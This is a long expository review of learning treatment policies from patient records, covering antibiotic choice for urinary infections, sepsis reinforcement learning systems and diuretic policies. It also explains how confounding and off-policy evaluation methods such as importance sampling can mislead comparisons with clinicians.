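Choosing the first antibiotic for an uncomplicated urinary tract infection comes close to meeting these conditions. The doctor usually has to prescribe before knowing which drugs will work, because a laboratory needs several days to grow the bacteria and test them. The tests cover several antibiotics, including ones the doctor did not prescribe, so researchers can look up the result for every option. Confounding by indication can't distort this comparison, because the doctor's choice doesn't affect the test results.

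*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used 15,806 such specimens from women at two Boston hospitals. It compared two first-line drugs, nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with two broader second-line drugs, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin. Bacteria resist the second-line drugs less often, but heavy use makes resistance more common in the population. A policy that considered only the predicted risk of resistance chose second-line drugs almost every time.

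To avoid this, Boominathan and colleagues gave each drug a combined score:

score = ω × (probability that the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is first-line, 0 if not)

The policy picks the drug with the highest score, so it chooses a second-line drug only if that drug's chance of working exceeds the best first-line drug's by more than (1 − ω)/ω. If ω is 0.9, the difference must be more than 11 percentage points. The records can't show what ω should be, because it expresses how much risk to accept for one patient to protect others from resistant bacteria.

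The table shows results for 3,941 specimens from later years than the training data. The last row follows from the nitrofurantoin resistance rate in the same specimens.

| Policy | Bacteria resisted the chosen drug | Second-line drug chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Greedy, with moderate use of second-line drugs | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Greedy, with very little use of second-line drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |
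| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

Both greedy policies beat the doctors on both measures, but so does giving everyone nitrofurantoin, which does nearly as well as the more restrictive greedy policy. Predictions for individual patients add more when the policy can use second-line drugs. Giving ciprofloxacin to a random 28.2% of patients and nitrofurantoin to the rest would have failed in about 9.7% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the less restrictive greedy policy.

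The same research group built a simpler rule, which picks the narrowest antibiotic that the model predicts will work. Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues tested it on 3,629 patients in *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*. It chose second-line drugs 67% less often than the doctors did, and ineffective drugs 18% less often. It chose a first-line drug in 1,157 cases where the doctor had chosen a second-line one, and the first-line drug would have worked in 92% of them.

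According to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*, the rule chose an ineffective drug in 9.8% of cases, while ideal use of the national treatment guidelines would have done so in 10.7%. The doctors' rate was about 12%, so following the guidelines would have achieved more than half of the rule's improvement over the doctors without a model.

A larger Israeli study of 711,099 infections found a similar benefit from predicting resistance. The review *Antimicrobial resistance crisis* reports that the study's program reduced mismatched treatment from over 8% to below 6%.

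### What a resistance test leaves out

A resistance test is a proxy for the patient's recovery. Jones, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Machine Learning to Assess the Management of Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection*, looked at patient outcomes instead, using insurance claims for 57,585 infections around Philadelphia to count return visits for a urinary infection or its complications within 30 days.

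Here researchers could see the outcome only for the drug each patient had received, so confounding by indication was again a problem. Patients who received fluoroquinolones, the class that includes ciprofloxacin, were eight years older on average and had more coexisting illnesses. Jones and colleagues gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for patients with similar characteristics. To maintain overlap, they excluded patients whose probability of receiving a given class was below 5% or above 95%.

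After these adjustments, return visits were 1.78 percentage points less common with first-line drugs than with fluoroquinolones. The resistance tests in Boston favoured the second-line drugs, so a policy based only on these tests would have chosen the class with more return visits. Jones and colleagues call their finding surprising. One explanation they offer is that doctors already avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole where resistance to it is common.

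To check for remaining confounding, they compared the groups on hernias, fractures and a benign breast condition, none of which should depend on the antibiotic, and found no differences. This is reassuring, but the test would miss a hidden factor that affects only urinary infections.

Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, try to include more of the relevant factors in the score. Their program predicts whether each of 13 antibiotics will work, as well as the risks of drug toxicity and of a dangerous bowel infection. It combines these predictions with facts such as cost and whether the drug comes as a tablet. The weights come from 49 British clinicians' rankings of fictional antibiotics. For severely ill patients, the program gives more weight to whether the drug will work.

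In a simulation with 336 emergency patients, the program chose an effective antibiotic from the World Health Organization's preferred group in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because nearly half of the patients had no recorded diagnosis of a urinary infection and their doctors may have been treating something else. Unlike the resistance tests, the toxicity predictions can also be confounded, because they come from patients who received antibiotics for a reason.

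The best evidence that such predictions can improve practice comes from a more cautious program. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) reports a randomised trial in 59 US hospitals. When a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic for a patient whose estimated risk of a highly resistant infection was below 10%, the program suggested a standard one. Use of broad antibiotics in the first three days fell by 17.4% compared with hospitals following their usual procedures, with no significant difference in length of stay or time to intensive care. The doctors also received training and feedback, so the prompts may not explain the whole reduction. According to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, reductions in four such trials ranged from 17% to 35%.

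### One-step policy improvement

For treatments that involve several decisions, a policy can still pick the option with the highest estimate, but the estimate can cover the whole course of care rather than just the next result. Let Q^β(h, a) be the expected outcome of that course if the patient receives treatment a now and clinicians, whose policy is β, make every later decision as usual. The records contain courses of this kind, so researchers can estimate Q^β without predicting the results of a policy that nobody followed.

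Choosing the treatment with the highest Q^β at every decision is one-step policy improvement. If the estimates are correct, the new policy does at least as well as the clinicians on average. Switching only today's treatment to the one with the highest Q^β can't make the expected outcome worse, and the same argument applies to each later decision.

In the antibiotic example, if doctors always prescribe a second course after a failure, Q^β is 91% for the broad drug and 98% for the narrow one, so the policy correctly starts with the narrow drug. But if they prescribe it to only half of the patients who need it, the figures fall to 90.5% and 89%, and the policy starts with the broad drug. It would be better to start with the narrow drug and always prescribe the second course. Finding that plan requires improving the later decision before evaluating the first, as methods that optimise the whole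 course of care do.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested whether the additional steps are worth it. Their one-step method first clones the behaviour in the records and estimates Q^β. It then improves the clone in one of three ways:

- It draws several actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest estimate.
- It maximises the estimate minus a penalty for departing from the clone.
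- It clones the recorded actions again, with more weight on those that have high estimates.

Each of these keeps the new policy near recorded behaviour, so it has fewer chances to choose a rare action whose estimated value happens to be too high. The tests used simulated robots, scored so that 100 is roughly expert performance. With data from a mediocre controller, a one-legged hopping robot scored 83.3 after one step of improvement and 54.2 under a version of the method that alternated between estimating and improving thousands of times.

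Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace much of the difference to estimates that are too high by chance. An iterative method chooses actions whose values are overestimated, uses those values to estimate the value of earlier actions, and then chooses again using the same data, so the errors spread and grow. When the researchers re-estimated the values from separate data, the overestimation disappeared, but the estimates still became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour.

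The iterative method can do better than a single step when the recorded actions were random. With such data, a simulated running robot scored 16.3 with the iterative method and 6.9 with one step. Iterating helps here because random data cover many actions, which makes the estimates more reliable, and because random behaviour is a poor guide to how well an action could turn out. Clinicians are usually skilled and concentrate on a few treatments, so their records favour a single step, at least as a first method to try.

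*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) divides one large policy improvement into several smaller ones, each staying close to the previous policy. When the total improvement was small, four steps did about as well as one (average scores of 69.1 and 66.6). When it was moderately larger, the single step often failed and four steps did much better (79.9 against 41.9). Smaller steps thus made the method less sensitive to its settings, but in some tests with a different learning method, the single-step policy did well and policies built in more steps collapsed.

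The actions in these robot datasets depended only on information that the learning program also received, so none of the results address confounding. In the cohort data without severity, Q^β would favour withholding the drug, just as the simple greedy estimate does. A penalty for departing from the clinicians' choices would limit the increase in deaths. If the penalty let the policy lower the share of treated patients only from 55% to 45%, deaths would rise from the sampling clone's 28.15% to 28.85%, instead of to 32%.

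## Policies optimised for outcomes over a whole course of care

One-step policy improvement changes one decision and assumes that clinicians will make all later decisions as usual. An optimal policy changes the later decisions too, and chooses the current treatment to fit them. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find such a policy from patient records alone.

### The Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning expresses its goal as a reward r_t, a number that the program receives after each decision. In intensive care, a common choice is 0 until the end of the stay, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if she dies. Let Q*(h, a) be the expected total of future rewards if a patient with history h receives treatment a now and the best possible treatment at every later decision. The Bellman equation defines this value through the values one step later:

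Q*(h_t, a_t) = E[ r_t + γ max_{a'} Q*(h_{t+1}, a') ]

E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The optimal policy picks the treatment with the highest Q*. Replacing the maximum with an average over the clinicians' choices gives Q^β, the value that one-step improvement uses.

With few decisions, one can solve the Bellman equation backwards from the last one. In the antibiotic example, the broad drug looked like the better start (90.5% cured, against 89%) because doctors prescribed a second course to only half of the patients who needed it. The backward calculation starts with the second decision, where the best choice is always to prescribe. A patient whose narrow course failed then has a 90% chance of being cured, so starting with the narrow drug cures 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of patients. Starting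 with the broad drug cures 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%.

Real patients have far too many possible histories for this. Q-learning instead begins with rough estimates and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(h_t, a_t) ← Q(h_t, a_t) + α [ r_t + γ max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a') − Q(h_t, a_t) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the program values a dose at 50. A patient in the records received that dose and was still in intensive care four hours later, so the reward is 0. The best dose for her new condition has an estimated value of 70. With γ = 0.99, the term r_t + γ max Q is 69.3. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the first dose rises to 50 + 0.1 × (69.3 − 50) = 51.93. Over many passes through the records, these corrections carry information about survival from the end of each stay back to the first decisions.

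The dose worth 70 does not have to be the one the patient's doctor gave. This lets the program combine parts of different patients' care. It could recommend an operation followed by the right drug even if every patient who had the operation then received the wrong one. But it also makes the program depend on estimates of what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently.

### The AI Clinician

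The best-known early attempt concerns sepsis, where doctors must balance intravenous fluids against vasopressors and guidelines leave much to their judgement. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, described each by 48 variables, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into a limited number of states. The method treated all patients in the same state as interchangeable.

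Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program used 80% of the admissions to estimate how likely patients were to move from one state to another after each action. It then applied policy iteration, which computes the value of every state under a policy, changes the policy to choose the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats until no change improves it. The resulting policy satisfies the Bellman equation for the estimated probabilities.

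Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the program from different clusterings. They kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining admissions, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians'. Without discounting, these values would correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%, but they are not literal death rates, since only 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

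Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose with the size of the gap. This pattern could appear even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' choices. A large gap is possible only if the actual or recommended dose is high, which happens mostly in very sick patients.

### High values for rarely used doses

In a 2019 critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, Russell Jeter and colleagues objected that actions clinicians rarely took can receive high but very noisy values. Greedy selection has the same weakness, but the Bellman equation also passes the error on to earlier decisions. In the worked update, suppose the patient's new condition also allowed a dose that only three patients had received, all of whom survived, and that its estimated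 value was 95. The maximum would then be 95 instead of 70, and the updated estimate for the earlier dose would be 54.4 instead of 51.9. The estimates for all other treatments that lead to that condition would rise in the same way.

Such cases are hard to avoid because there are so many combinations of state and action. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used 200 states and 30 actions, which makes 6,000 pairs. Their 335,703 recorded steps average about 56 per pair, but clinicians don't spread their choices evenly. The most common vasopressor dose is zero, so many pairs have few examples or none.

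The AI Clinician's developers answered the critique figure by figure in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), which also gives more details of the method. Whoever is right about the AI Clinician, the problem is general, and many later methods exclude or penalise actions with little data behind them.

### What "optimal" leaves open

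A policy is optimal only for a particular reward, and small changes to the reward can change the treatment it recommends. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues first rewarded only survival to discharge. Using the same records, they then added a smaller reward at each step for lowering the patient's predicted risk of death. The average amount of fluid recommended fell by 13.6%, from 485 to 419 ml per four hours, and the policy recommended vasopressors less often in patients with sepsis.

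A reward for short-term results can also conflict with the outcome that matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) used data from 50,021 operations to develop a policy that chose fluid and vasopressor doses every 15 minutes. The policy was meant to avoid both low blood pressure during surgery and kidney injury afterwards. One version of the reward added 3 points for each step with normal blood pressure and subtracted 3 otherwise, while kidney injury made a difference of 30 points. If the kidney reward counts once per operation, 75 minutes of normal rather than abnormal blood pressure count as much as avoiding kidney injury. The researchers dropped a version they tried because its actions were less like the physicians' and its higher scores were associated with more kidney injury.

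The recorded information matters just as much. When the invented cohort's records leave out severity, the best available policy is to treat everyone, but a program that learned from those records would treat no one, which is the worst policy available. "Optimal" in a paper's title usually means optimal according to the model, and treating no one is optimal in that sense.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found signs of this bias in real data. When a state contained both patients in septic shock and healthier ones, the healthier patients received less treatment and did better, which made treatment look harmful. They reduced the bias by giving more weight to variables associated with treatments and outcomes before forming the clusters. Patients with and without shock in the same state then received more similar doses. This weighting can only separate patients who differ in the recorded variables.

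A program can also use information that doctors could not yet have seen. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Clinician did this with some laboratory values.

### The length of a time step

A patient's record has no natural time steps, so developers have to choose how to divide it. The four-hour step used by the AI Clinician became the custom. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies on sepsis, ten of which used only four-hour steps.

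Within a four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure may collapse, a doctor may start a vasopressor, and the pressure may recover. The data for that step would then combine a nearly normal average pressure with a high dose, but omit the drop that prompted the dose. According to Sun and Tang, Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician's steps for missing such rapid changes.

Shorter steps keep events in order but require more decisions. Over 72 hours, a policy makes 18 decisions with four-hour steps and 72 with one-hour steps. Shortening the steps can also unintentionally change the goal if the discount factor per step stays the same. Sun and Tang trained their policies with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, survival 72 hours away counts for 83% of its full value with four-hour steps (0.99^18), but 48% with one-hour steps (0.99^72).

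To compare step lengths, Sun and Tang trained policies on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, divided into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. They scored each policy on test records divided at each step length. Survival earned 100 points and death none, and the clinicians scored 94.09. The table shows results for two of the four test step lengths.

| Policy's time step | Score, one-hour records | Effective sample size | Score, four-hour records | Effective sample size |
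|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour time steps gave the best and most stable results overall. But the differences are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The ranking also changed when they used a neural network to model the clinicians' choices during training. The study provides stronger evidence that the time step affects the policy than that any particular length is right.

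### Planning inside a learned patient model

Q-learning learns values directly from recorded steps. The alternative is to train a patient dynamics model first and then test treatments on simulated patients. The AI Clinician did this in a simple form, with a table of transition probabilities as its patient model. Later systems replace the table with a neural network, which can describe patients in more detail.

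In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) trained a network to predict how a patient's measurements would change over the next four hours. Its simulations matched the general trend in organ failure for some patients but not others, and became less accurate the longer they ran. Raghu and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate the clinicians' treatment decisions and used it as the starting point for a new policy. They simulated ten steps at a time and adjusted the new policy towards higher rewards, keeping the adjustments small so that it stayed close to the clinicians' decisions.

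On one off-policy estimate, clinicians scored 10.2 and the learned policy 10.8. A mixed policy that used the learned policy only for moderately ill patients, and left the mildest and most severe cases to clinicians, scored 12.1. The opposite mixture scored 7.6. This pattern fits the fact that the simulator was less accurate for the mildest and most severe cases. But another estimator scored all of these policies between 9.33 and 9.36.

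A newer system, *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025), summarises the patient's history as a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes under treatment. The model also receives the time since each measurement was last taken, because a missing test can be informative. The policy trains first on courses made up of 50 recorded steps followed by 10 simulated ones, and then on simulated courses of 15 steps.

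In the latest version of their paper, Xu and colleagues estimate that 14.25% of patients with sepsis would die under medDreamer, compared with 23.44% under clinicians. For patients on ventilators, the estimates are 12.44% and 18.27%. The team derived these rates from the relationship between predicted reward and deaths in the records, because nobody used medDreamer to treat patients.

The sepsis figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the reduction as 11.19 percentage points, but its table implies 9.19, and the printed confidence interval for the 14.25% rate starts at 14.6%. A survey, *World Models* (2026), reports relative reductions of 20.9% for sepsis and 16.0% for ventilation, whereas the rates above imply 39% and 32%. The size of any benefit is therefore very uncertain, even if the estimation method is sound.

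SepsisAgent, the language model trained by Wu and colleagues, uses a simulator to test up to three combinations of fluid and vasopressor at a time before each decision. The simulator predicts the patient's condition four hours later, and the model can test more combinations before choosing one. After the imitation stages, Wu and colleagues trained it on whole simulated stays. The reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with smaller amounts for changes in organ failure and lactate and a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. On one off-policy estimate, SepsisAgent scored 10.01, against 5.06 for clinicians and 8.72 for the best earlier reinforcement learning policy. On another, that earlier policy scored higher, at 12.07 against 11.14.

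### How a policy can exploit errors in its simulator

An optimiser selects the treatment with the best predicted result, so it tends to favour treatments whose benefits are overestimated. Suppose clinicians gave certain patients up to three litres of fluid, and each litre raised survival by 4 percentage points from a base of 70%. A simulator fitted to their records may extend this trend and predict 94% survival with six litres. But suppose each litre after the third harms the lungs and lowers survival by 6 points. Survival would then be 82% with three litres and only 64% with six. A policy trained in this simulator would still choose six litres. Simulating more patients would not reveal the mistake, because the same simulator would generate their outcomes.

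Over many steps, a policy can lead simulated patients into states that the records hardly cover, where the model's errors are larger. Short rollouts limit this problem. In medDreamer's first phase, rollouts of 10 imagined steps gave slightly better off-policy scores than rollouts of 30 or 50.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how unreliable a simulator's predictions can be. SepsisAgent used the simulator to compare giving a 76-year-old man a low, medium or very high amount of fluid. The predicted lactate values were 2.3, 2.8 and 1.3, and the predicted urine output over four hours was 56, 1,719 and 679 ml. Neither consistently rises or falls as the dose increases. The agent chose the very high amount, mainly because of the low lactate. The simulator had previewed a heart rate of 82 for that choice, but produced 54 when the agent placed the order. It also gave one of the patient's liver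 enzymes a value of −10.7, which is impossible.

In 241 simulated stays reviewed by four experts, three general-purpose language models with access to the simulator gave overdoses in 7.1% to 10.3% of stays, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to selecting treatments for quick improvements, such as a rise in blood pressure, despite later harm. Such greedy selection could happen even with a perfect simulator. For one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, access to the simulator lowered an off-policy estimate of the policy's value from 8.17 to 4.05.

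A policy can raise its score inside a simulator by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, so the score can't be used to detect this exploitation. Xu and colleagues show that medDreamer's expected reward rose steadily during training, but this would also happen if the policy were getting better at finding its simulator's mistakes. Any confounding in the records a simulator learned from also affects the policy.

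### From imitation to optimisation

Imitation and optimisation are the two ends of a range. A policy can occupy any point between them if it maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the clinician policy, written β:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t − λ D_KL(π(· | h_t) ‖ β(· | h_t)) ) ]

As in the anaesthesia model's training loss, D_KL measures the divergence from clinicians and λ sets its price. For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form:

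π(a | h) = β(a | h) e^{Q(h, a)/λ} / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula starts from the clinicians' probabilities and raises those of treatments with better estimated results. With a very large λ, the exponent is close to zero and the policy is a clone that samples its actions. As λ approaches zero, the policy always takes the treatment with the highest estimate. The table applies the formula to the invented cohort, with Q as the estimated probability of survival.

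| Penalty λ | Deaths, severity recorded | Deaths, severity not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 23.60% | 28.15% |
| 1 | 23.41% | 28.57% |
| 0.1 | 22.51% | 31.32% |
| 0.02 | 22.04% | 32.00% |
| Close to 0 (pure optimisation) | 22.00% | 32.00% |

Weakening the penalty reduces deaths if the estimates are right and increases them if they are confounded. Developers cannot tell from the records which column applies to their hospital, so their choice of λ reflects how far they trust the estimates. λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value from one study has no meaning in another. SepsisAgent's training used a penalty of this kind with a coefficient of 0.001. In this type of training, the penalty normally measures how far the model has moved from where it stood when practice began, which here was a model trained to imitate clinicians.

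Another approach is to forbid unusual treatments. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the method Sun and Tang used, ignores any action whose estimated probability under the clinician policy falls below a threshold. It ignores these actions both when taking the maximum in the Bellman equation and when making the final choice, so a rare dose that happened to be followed by good outcomes cannot raise the estimated value of earlier decisions.

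The limit does not protect against confounding when both options are common. In the cohort without severity recorded, clinicians gave the drug to 55% of patients and withheld it from 45%, so a threshold of 25% would allow both choices, and the policy would still withhold the drug from everyone. With severity recorded, the same threshold would allow only the majority's choice in each group, which happens to be the better one. If most clinicians had been wrong, the threshold would have ruled out the better treatment.

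A program can also offer several treatments instead of one. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the records to see how much the estimated value of each dose varied. Their program rejects doses that are significantly worse than the best one, accepts the rest, and marks those that clinicians never gave to patients in that state. A doctor can then choose among the accepted doses using information the program lacks.

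The accepted sets excluded 69.9% of the clinicians' actual decisions. One possible reason is the statistical test, which compares collections of resampled estimates. With enough resampling, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in such a test. Resampling also captures only chance variation. If sicker patients tended to receive a certain dose, every resample would contain the same bias, and the program could reject that dose at a high level of statistical confidence.

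### PROP-RL: deciding when to differ from clinicians

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these safeguards in a method called PROP-RL. Loop diuretics make the body excrete fluid and can relieve breathlessness when fluid collects in the lungs. Doctors often disagree about when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019 by patients who needed extra oxygen within a day of admission.

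The program makes one decision each morning at six, for up to eight days: whether to give a loop diuretic. It sorts patients into 60 states based on 243 features, and its reward is +100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for death. Three rules restrict how it can differ from clinicians:

- It avoids actions that clinicians seldom chose in that state.
- It marks down actions whose results are uncertain.
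- It leaves the decision to the clinician in states where neither option makes much difference to the predicted outcome.

The results of clustering and training can depend on how the data are split, so Lee, Tang and colleagues compared settings across ten random splits of the 2015–2018 records. They then tested the final policy on 6,805 stays from 2019.

The policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states and recommended the majority's choice in 22. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, while clinicians gave one about a third of the time. Overall, it disagreed with clinicians' decisions 21% of the time, while clinicians' decisions differed from one another slightly more often, 23% of the time.

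| 2019 test patients | Stays | Estimated deaths, clinicians | Estimated deaths, PROP-RL | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) |
| Stays that included either of the two states | 2,152 | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

The reductions amount to about 35 deaths among all test patients and 34 in the smaller group. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from stays that included one of the two states where the policy departed from the majority. The effective sample sizes were about 3,168 for the whole test set and 550 for the smaller group, far more than in most of the sepsis studies.

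Lee, Tang and colleagues could not reliably evaluate any version of the policy without the rule for leaving decisions to clinicians, because none reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. When they kept the rule but used only one data split and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.46%, higher than the clinicians'.

The patients in the two states were about 69 years old on average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which could explain why doctors hesitated to give a diuretic. Lee, Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may still benefit because they had high levels of BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. This reasoning fits the first state, where BNP averaged 540, better than the second, where it averaged 406, compared with 397 among all patients.

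Doctors may also have given the drug to the patients in the two states who seemed best able to tolerate it. If the records didn't capture that judgement, the policy's estimated benefit would be too large. A trial could determine the actual benefit by randomly assigning patients in these two states to a daily diuretic or usual care.

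## How learned policies are tested against clinicians

Most results for learned policies come from records of patients whom clinicians treated using their own judgment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their policy on people in a prospective trial, two used simulated patients, and the other 45 relied entirely on existing records.

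### Comparing patients whose care matched the policy

A concordance analysis groups patients, or individual decisions, by whether the clinician did what the policy would have recommended, and compares outcomes between the groups. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, used this method to support a policy that adjusts the strength of herbal treatment for this bowel disease. After visits where the doctor's choice matched the policy, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% after other visits.

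A match between the doctor's treatment and the policy's may just mean the case was easy. When a patient is stable, the doctor and the policy will probably both leave the treatment unchanged. When a patient is getting worse, there are more options to disagree about, and the patient is more likely to do badly whichever one the doctor picks.

In the invented cohort, this can make a harmful policy look good. Suppose the policy is to give the drug to no one. Of the 450 untreated patients, whose care matched the policy, 10.2% died, compared with 34.5% of the 550 treated patients. But following the policy would raise the overall death rate from 23.6% to 32%.

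End-of-life decisions can also make a policy look better than it is. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their policies recommended vasopressors increasingly often as patients with sepsis approached death. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and that the data did not include these decisions. Such patients receive care that conflicts with the policy and then die, so a concordance analysis counts their deaths in the policy's favour.

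### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each patient a weight, so that the records resemble those the new policy would have produced. The weights follow from the chain rule. The probability of a patient's record is a product of the clinicians' treatment probabilities and the patient dynamics. A new policy π changes only the treatment probabilities. Dividing the record's probability under π by its probability under the clinician policy β therefore cancels the patient dynamics and leaves

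w = ∏_t π(a_t | h_t) / β(a_t | h_t)

If the policy would choose a patient's treatments twice as often as clinicians do, that patient counts twice. If the policy would never choose one of her treatments, she counts for nothing. The estimated result of the policy is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes Y:

V̂(π) = Σ_i w_i Y_i / Σ_i w_i

This version is called weighted importance sampling. An older version divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights, which can produce impossible results such as a death rate above 100%.

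An analyst could use this method on the cohort to evaluate the policy of giving the drug to no one. If the records omit severity, β gives every patient a 45% chance of going without the drug. Each untreated patient then gets a weight of 1/0.45, or 2.22, and each treated patient gets a weight of zero. With these weights, the 450 untreated patients count as 1,000 and their 46 deaths count as 102. The estimated death rate is 10.2%, the same misleading figure as in the concordance analysis.

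If the records include severity, the weights can account for it. Only 10% of the severely ill patients went without the drug, so each of those 50 patients gets a weight of 10. Among the mild patients, 80% went without it, so each of those 400 gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. With 30 deaths in the first group and 16 in the second, the weighted number of deaths is 30 × 10 + 16 × 1.25 = 320 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 32%.

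| Policy | Estimate, severity not recorded | Estimate, severity recorded | True death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for no one | 10.2% | 32% | 32% |
| Drug for everyone | 34.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Drug for the severely ill only | Impossible to follow | 22% | 22% |
| Clinicians | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

The last row shows a limit of a common check. Lee, Tang and colleagues estimated the death rate under the clinicians' own policy in 2019 at 6.2%, which matched the true rate. A mismatch would have meant that practice had changed or that their patient states described it badly. But in the cohort, the estimate for clinicians is correct whether or not it accounts for severity, so this check cannot detect an unrecorded reason for treatment.

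### Why no treatment scores well in sepsis data

Real evaluations have produced results similar to the 10.2%. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) notes that in several sepsis studies, a policy of never using the drugs in question scored high relative to current practice. Those studies used the same evaluation methods to argue for their learned policies.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues compared the estimated values of four sepsis treatment policies. The no-treatment policy never gave vasopressors and always gave the lowest amount of fluid. Its estimated value was higher than that of random dosing and not significantly different from the clinicians'. Their learned policy scored highest, but its fluid doses were more like the no-treatment policy's than the clinicians'.

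Many patients with sepsis don't need vasopressors, so a policy of withholding them is right much of the time. The policy is dangerous for patients in shock, but nearly all of them receive the drugs, so the records contain few examples of the harm. The untreated patients in shock are probably either healthier than their recorded measurements suggest or dying after a decision to stop treatment. If the healthier patients outnumber the dying ones, withholding vasopressors looks safe.

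A no-treatment policy is a useful test of the evaluation method. If this policy scores as well as clinicians in a disease where doctors know that treatment saves lives, the method can't be trusted to rank a learned policy above clinicians. A low score for no treatment would be reassuring, but comparisons between doses could still be biased.

Different kinds of estimators can overestimate a learned policy's value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Michael Oberst and David Sontag with simulated sepsis patients and hidden confounders. Because the patients were simulated, they could run the learned policy and see its true results. Importance sampling, a method that relied on a learned patient model, and a method that replayed individual patients under different treatments all overestimated the policy's value.

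### How quickly the matching patients run out

Even with perfect records, importance sampling needs patients whose whole treatment the policy could have chosen. If a fixed policy matches the clinicians' choice half the time at each of ten steps, only about 10 of 10,000 patients (10,000 × 0.5^10) match at every step, and each has a weight of 1,024. If two of these patients die, the estimated death rate is 20%, and one more death would raise it to 30%. With 18 steps, as in decisions every four hours for three days, even 100,000 patients would probably not include one complete match.

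The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 1.2, because the tenth patient determines almost the whole result.

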